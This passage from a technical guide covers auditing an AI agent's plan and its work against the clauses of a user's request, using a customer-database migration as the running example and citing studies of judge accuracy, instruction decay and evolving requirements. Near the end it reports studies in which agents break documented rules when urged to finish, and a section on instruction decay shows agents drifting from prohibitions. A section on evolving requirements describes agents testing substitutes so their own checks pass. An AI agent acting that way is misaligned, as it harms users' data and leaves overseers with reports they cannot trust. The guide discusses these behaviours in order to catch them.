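More than two-thirds of the auditor's findings would be wrong, even though it classifies each clause correctly four times out of five. Intact clauses outnumber lost ones nine to one, so a modest error rate on the intact clauses produces most of the findings.

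The numbers are invented, but a real auditor of plans had similar results. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used separate model judges to assess different aspects of an agent's work, including how well its plan suited the goal. People had labelled 14 planning errors in 59 agent traces. The plan judge caught 10 of them (71%), but only 37% of its reports matched a labelled error, which implies about 17 false alarms. The share of its reports that were correct is probably somewhat higher, because the people had missed some real errors that the judges caught.

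There are several ways to change the result in the invented example:

| Arrangement | True findings | False findings | Share real | Lost clauses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1.6 | 3.6 | 31% | 0.4 |
| Discard findings without good evidence | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% | 0.4 |
| Keep only what a second auditor also finds | 1.28 | 0.72 | 64% | 0.72 |
| Keep what either auditor finds | 1.92 | 6.48 | 23% | 0.08 |

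The second row is based on the optimistic assumption that the evidence rule removes three-quarters of the false findings and no true ones. If the auditor reports that the plan doesn't back up the old database, it can't quote a clause that asks for a backup, so the rule removes that finding. But the auditor might also claim that S1 violates C3, quoting "Don't change the old database" and "Read the active customers from the old database". Both quotations are real, but the finding is wrong because reading a database doesn't change it. Someone therefore has to check that the quotations support the verdict.

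The last two rows assume that the auditors have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. If they made exactly the same mistakes, a second audit would leave the share at 31%. Real pairs of models presumably fall between these two cases.

The best arrangement depends on who handles the findings. A user can compare eight findings with a short plan in a few minutes, so it makes sense to keep everything either auditor reports. An agent that repairs its plan automatically may damage a sound step each time it acts on a false finding, so it needs stronger evidence.

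When the audit covers code, running the code can provide that evidence. Jin and Chen built a filter that ran each rejected program and the reviewer's proposed fix on tests, and generally overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while most models accepted slightly more faulty code. But the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, which a user's agent wouldn't have, and it needed the prompt that caused the most false rejections. With the filter, GPT-4o's false rejection rates were still 23.2% on HumanEval and 40.0% on MBPP, about the same as when it simply answered yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with the filter than with the yes-or-no question.

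### Dividing the audit among several models

A single auditor that looks for every kind of error tends to miss errors that specialised auditors catch. Jia and colleagues compared their specialised judges with one general judge on the same 59 records, which contained 281 labelled errors of all kinds. The specialised judges together caught 95% of the errors, and the general judge caught 55%. The gap was widest for minor errors, where the specialised judges caught 80.7% and the general judge less than 30%. Telling the general judge how the agent system worked barely changed how many errors it caught.

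Part of that gain comes from keeping everything that any judge reports, as in the last row of the table above, which also accumulates false alarms. The specialised judges also had worked examples from similar records. Still, the result supports splitting a clause audit into separate jobs, with one model comparing the clause lists, another examining the links to plan steps, and a third looking for violations that the checks would miss.

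Models can also argue about individual links. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* compares TRACER, the single-agent method described earlier, with two others that review the links. In CORRECTOR, a critic looks for wrong links among those that the first agent proposed, and another agent then revises the list. In DEBATER, one agent argues for links and another against them, and a judge decides. All three used GPT-5, on three software systems with 987 known links:

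| Method | Share of proposed links that were right | Share of known links found |
|---|---|---|
| TRACER, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| TRACER, broad prompt | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| CORRECTOR | 26.9% | 66.5% |
| DEBATER, cautious prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% |
| DEBATER, broad prompt | 24.5% | 71.0% |

The figures are averages over the three systems. In total, CORRECTOR returned 1,956 fewer false links than TRACER with the broad prompt, but also 148 fewer true ones. The paper gives more weight to finding true links, because an analyst who suspects that one is missing may have to search all the code for it.

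In a clause audit, keeping a false link is usually worse than losing a true one, because a false link can hide a dropped clause. Removing 13 false links for every true one lost is therefore worthwhile, although most of the links CORRECTOR kept were still wrong. The systems it was tested on have over a hundred code files each, so matching eight clauses to five plan steps should be much easier.

### Repairing and auditing again

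One audit rarely finds everything. Calboreanu reports nine rounds of audits on AEGIS, a working system of seven agents with 7,152 lines of written instructions in eight files. Claude models checked the instructions for consistency with each other, not with a user's request, and someone repaired the defects between rounds. The rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, in that order.

The count sometimes rose, probably because repairs created new inconsistencies and because the auditors began to read more files together. In the first two rounds they read one file at a time, so they couldn't see that one agent's output used `priority_score` while the next agent expected `fix_priority`. They didn't find that mismatch until round 8. Likewise, once an auditor of the database plan has written its own clause list, it should see the request, the plan and the checks together.

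Later audits can also undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The Linux program grep, which searches text, has an option that limits how many matching lines it reports. An auditor claimed that the program should reject a negative limit, and the agent changed the code. The next auditor reread the manual, found that a negative limit means no limit, and had the change reversed. The same program also lacked an option described in the manual, which an auditor noticed only after four audits and two sets of tests had failed to catch it. Shafique and colleagues therefore warn against treating an auditor's acceptance as strong evidence that a program is complete.

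Knowing when to stop is also hard. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row. With the error rates in the invented example, a perfect plan with 20 clauses would pass an audit with no false findings only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). An agent told to continue until the audit is clean would keep changing a plan that was already right. The share of false findings also grows as repairs succeed, and with one lost clause left, only about 17% of findings would be real. So the loop needs a maximum number of rounds, and disputed findings should go to the user.

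If good evidence cuts the false alarm rate to 5%, a perfect plan would pass about 36% of the time, and a plan with one lost clause about 7.5%. One clean audit would therefore be almost five times as likely for the perfect plan. Two clean audits would be more than 22 times as likely, but only if the second auditor's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both auditors tend to miss that clause for the same reason, the second clean audit adds almost no evidence.

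## Keeping the trace valid while the agent works and the request changes

A matrix describes one request and one plan at one moment, but both can change during a long task. The agent may depart from its plan, like the one that planned a scrolling mechanism for `less` and never built it. Instructions from the start of a long session may lose their influence. Later edits may break finished work, and the user may add, change or withdraw clauses. The ticks don't change automatically in any of these cases, so someone has to update the matrix.

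### The state of a clause

Each row of the matrix needs two more entries. One records whether the clause still applies:

- **Active:** the user still wants it.
- **Replaced:** the user has changed it, and the row names the clause that took its place.
- **Withdrawn:** the user no longer wants it, and nothing takes its place.

The other entry records the version of the work that last passed the clause's check. "C7 passed" then becomes "C7 passed on version 3", and that pass expires if version 4 changes anything the check depends on. A version has to cover everything the agent delivers. For the customer records, that is the script, the new database and the report.

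Only the user can replace or withdraw a clause. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) applies the same rule to lasting instructions in a conversation, which bind the model until the user updates or revokes them. Replaced and withdrawn clauses should stay in the matrix so that someone who rereads the original request can see why the work no longer follows it.

Several events make earlier passes doubtful:

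| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the script, the data or the report | Checks for every clause the edit could affect |
| The agent departs from a plan step | Checks for the clauses linked to that step, after someone re-examines the links |
| The user adds a clause | The new check, and checks for clauses that share its steps |
| The user changes a clause | The revised check, including a deliberate violation |
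| The user withdraws a clause | Checks for clauses that shared its steps, once the agent has removed the unwanted work |
| An assumption behind a link proves false | Checks for the clauses that relied on it |
| The agent is about to report that it has finished | Every check for an active clause, on the final version |

The final run is necessary because the agent may misjudge what an edit affects. The earlier runs help the agent find damage while it can still tell which edit caused it.

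### Instructions that lose influence in a long session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents keep following rules as a session gets longer. In each of 4,416 trials across 12 models, an agent investigated an invented fault in a web application. On the second turn (a turn is one user message and the agent's response), the agent read a policy file with eight rules for its responses, three requiring something and five prohibiting something. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against each rule by matching text.

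In some trials, Gamage also gave the agent descriptions of 20 extra tools to lengthen the text it had to process. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3, the study's main example, followed each rule without those descriptions, in 30 trials at each turn:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
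| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed tag | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

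The paper's abstract reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. But that drop is for the bullet-point rule alone, and three of the other four prohibitions never fell below 87%. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule, and those results differ a lot between models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also ended its summary with the required tag less than half the time at every turn. Gemma 4 followed all eight rules in every trial without the extra tools.

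The title's contrast between prohibitions and requirements is therefore too broad, but the results show that some models gradually stop following some rules that go against their usual behavior. They also show that a response can visibly comply with one rule while breaking another, so an agent that still ends every message in the required way may have stopped following C3 (leave the old database unchanged). Gamage tested only formatting rules and leaves open whether compliance with more serious prohibitions would decline at the same rate.

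Gamage favors the explanation that the model attends less to the policy file as other text accumulates, though the study couldn't observe attention directly. The model may also copy its earlier responses. These all contain the required phrase, but they give the model nothing to copy when the rule is to avoid bullet points. Once the agent has used bullet points, that response becomes an example of breaking the rule.

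Zhu and Yuan found much less decay over shorter conversations. They gave seven models one lasting rule per conversation and counted a response as successful only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a follow-up that used six of the models and only rules about numbers, format and logic, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50.

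They also checked whether the models had forgotten the rules they broke. For each of the 79 failures in the main test, they asked the model to restate its instructions in a separate copy of the conversation, and in 70 cases it could. (Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the pattern was similar without it.) Asking an agent whether it remembers a clause is therefore a poor substitute for checking its work.

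Repeating the rules seems to help models follow them. Gamage recommends repeating them before compliance drops but reports no test of this. Zhu and Yuan tested it. At turn 12, a reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 65.6%. Listing the active rules at every turn, checking each response and allowing up to two retries raised the rate to 78.4%.

But the list has to be current. In 35 further cases, the user changed or revoked the rule partway through. The models followed the old rule in 1 case when they had only the conversation, in 26 when the researchers supplied an outdated list of active rules, and in none when the list was updated. An agent that rereads its clause list every few steps may therefore do worse than one without a list if the list is missing the user's latest changes.

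### New work that breaks old work

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks in which the user adds requirements in stages. In one task, the user asks for a menu that creates connected shapes in a drawing program, and later asks for the connectors to follow when someone drags a shape. At each stage, tests cover every requirement so far and the features the program had at the start. If the program fails a requirement the user has already stated, the agent receives a report and can try up to twice to fix the problem.

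The researchers tested 12 models and counted several kinds of event:

| Event | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement based on new information worked after the agent's first response | 717 of 927 | 77.3% |
| A requirement that had passed failed a later check | 73 of 642 | 11.4% |
| A failed stage passed completely within two repairs | 113 of 733 | 15.4% |
| A single failed requirement passed within two repairs | 91 of 455 | 20.0% |
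| After such a single repair, another stated requirement was still unmet | 19 of 91 | 20.9% |

Agents usually met the newest request but had much more trouble meeting all the requirements together. An agent that reran only the failed check would have counted all 91 single repairs as complete, including the 19 that left another requirement unmet. In some of those 19 cases, the other requirement may never have been met, so the repair didn't necessarily break it.

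GPT-6 Astra kept every previously working requirement included in the 11.4% figure, while Grok 4.6 kept the smallest share. On a chat program called NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first requirement after a failure report, then introduced an error while working on the second. It added features through four more stages without fixing the error and finished with one of six requirements working.

Adding requirements in stages wasn't harmful in itself. Agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once and 51.6% when they received them in stages, even without failure reports. Each new message gave the agent another chance to work on the program, which probably helped. When agents also received failure reports, they completed 64.1%.

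Rerunning checks helps only if the checks can detect the damage. Feng and colleagues examined the 263 runs that still failed with both new requests and failure reports. In 75.3% of them, the agent hadn't tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a substitute such as an internal function. An agent could repeat such a check after every edit and keep getting a pass. FeatureLoop doesn't test withdrawn clauses, because its requirements only accumulate.

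### RepoTrace: renewing the links each round

An agent can also break earlier work by editing the wrong part of the program. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in records from EvoCode-Bench, a set of 26 programming tasks that add a new requirement each round. In failed rounds after the first, 2,132 of 3,865 source-file changes (55.16%) were to files that were unchanged in the human-written reference solution.

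This is some evidence that agents stray from what a requirement calls for, but an equally valid design can involve different files. The figure also covers only failed rounds, so it doesn't show whether successful agents strayed less.

The researchers' system, RepoTrace, draws up a new set of links between requirements and code before the agent starts each round:

1. A program scans the source files for imports and function calls, works out which files depend on which, and compares the result with the previous round.
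2. A language model reads the new requirement, the list of files and the records of earlier requirements. It names the files and functions that the agent will probably need to change, the behaviour that must hold afterwards, and any earlier features at risk.
3. RepoTrace adds a message to the user's requirement with these links, the earlier requirements and an instruction to test the existing features. It then saves the new record for the next round.

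The paper illustrates this with JobForge, a command-line tool that an agent builds over nine rounds. Round 6 adds a `schedule` command, and round 7 adds a `critical` command. Without RepoTrace, the agent added `critical` to the code that directs each command to its function, but left `schedule` without a call to its function, so scheduling stopped working. With RepoTrace, the message included a new file for `critical`, the `schedule` requirement and an instruction to keep earlier features working. The agent added the new command separately, and both commands worked.

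The dependency scan probably contributed little in this example. It had found no dependencies between the 13 files, and the message listed no earlier features at risk. The reminder about `schedule` may have been enough, but the experiments compare the full system only with agents that have no such help, so they can't separate the reminder's effect from the scan's.

The overall improvement was large for some models. A round earns a reward of 1 if every test passes, including tests from earlier rounds, and 0 otherwise. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in an agent framework called Terminus-2, the average reward over ten rounds rose from 0.163 to 0.371. The average pass rate on earlier rounds' tests rose from 57.06% to 89.46%. (The abstract describes this as a 56.78% reduction in errors, but that number is the relative increase in the pass rate. The failure rate fell by about three-quarters.)

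The same model's share of rounds passed also rose in Claude Code, from 44.65% to 54.87%. In Terminus-2, GLM-5.2 gained about 20 percentage points and MiniMax-M3 about 5, while Qwen3.7-Max did slightly worse.

RepoTrace records its analysis of each requirement before the agent has written any code for it. Liu and colleagues note that these records don't certify that the agent completed anything, but the message in the JobForge example still labels earlier rounds "already-implemented". If the agent had failed to build `schedule` in round 6, the round 7 message could still have given it that label. A clause matrix avoids this problem if it leaves the "last verified" entry blank until a check has passed.

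### A clause that turns out to be impossible

Suppose the new database accepts only digits and a plus sign in its phone field. The agent can't store "ask for Jim, ext. 4" there, so it can't satisfy C5 (keep unconvertible numbers as they are) without changing the table's design, which the user didn't ask for. It should stop work on those records, report the conflict, and list possible options, such as putting the text in a notes field. C5 stays active and unmet until the user decides.

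Pressure to finish makes agents more likely to break rules. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule. The agents could always stop and report, but prompts to keep going raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs across four models. In the three models with publicly available weights, a simulated user who questioned each step lowered the rate from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without prompts to keep going.

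### Updating the example: "leave out test accounts"

By now the agent has corrected its plan for the customer records. S1 reads every customer. S2 converts the phone numbers, keeping and listing any it can't convert. S3 updates a record if its customer number is already in the new database and inserts it otherwise. The agent has removed S4, the index step, from the plan, and S5 prints both counts. The agent has run version 1 of the script, all eight checks have passed, and each database holds 1,000 customers. Then the user writes, "Leave out test accounts."

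The agent first has to find out what counts as a test account. It finds 12 likely records in the old database, and the user confirms the list. The matrix then changes as follows:

| Clause | State | Plan steps | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Copy the records | Active | S1, S3 | Run again, leaving the 12 test accounts out of the comparison |
| C2 Every record | Replaced by C9 | None | None |
| C3 Old database unchanged | Active | None | Compare again with the fingerprint from before the job |
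| C4 International format | Active | S2 | Run again |
| C5 Keep unconvertible numbers | Active | S2 | Run again |
| C6 List those numbers | Active | S2 | Run again on a new report |
| C7 No duplicates on a second run | Active | S3 | Run the new script twice |
| C8 Counts from both databases | Active | S5 | Count again, expecting 1,000 and 988 |
| C9 Every record except test accounts | Active (new) | S1, S3 | Look for each of the other 988 customers in the new database |
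| C10 No test accounts in the new database | Active (new) | S1, S6 | Look for each of the 12 test accounts there |

C9 and C10 are separate because the agent could violate either one alone, by losing a real customer or by keeping a test account.

Besides changing S1 to skip the test accounts, the agent needs to add a step, S6, that deletes them from the new database. Version 1 has already copied them there, and S3 only inserts and updates records, so rerunning the script would never remove them. S6 would violate C3 if it connected to the old database by mistake, so the C3 check matters more than before.

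Some other results change too. If two of the test accounts have phone numbers that the script can't convert, the old report lists two customers who are no longer in the new database. The two counts now differ by 12, and the agent should explain why, or the user may think the script lost customers.

The checks for C9 and C10 should use the list the user confirmed, because a script that skipped every name containing "test" would leave out a real customer called Testa. An auditor now needs both of the user's messages, because the 12 test accounts would look like missing customers to someone who had read only the original request.

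If the user decides to keep the test accounts after all, C10 is withdrawn and a new clause with C2's original wording replaces C9. The agent removes S6, restores the original S1 and runs the script again. It can still copy the 12 accounts, because C3 kept them in the old database.
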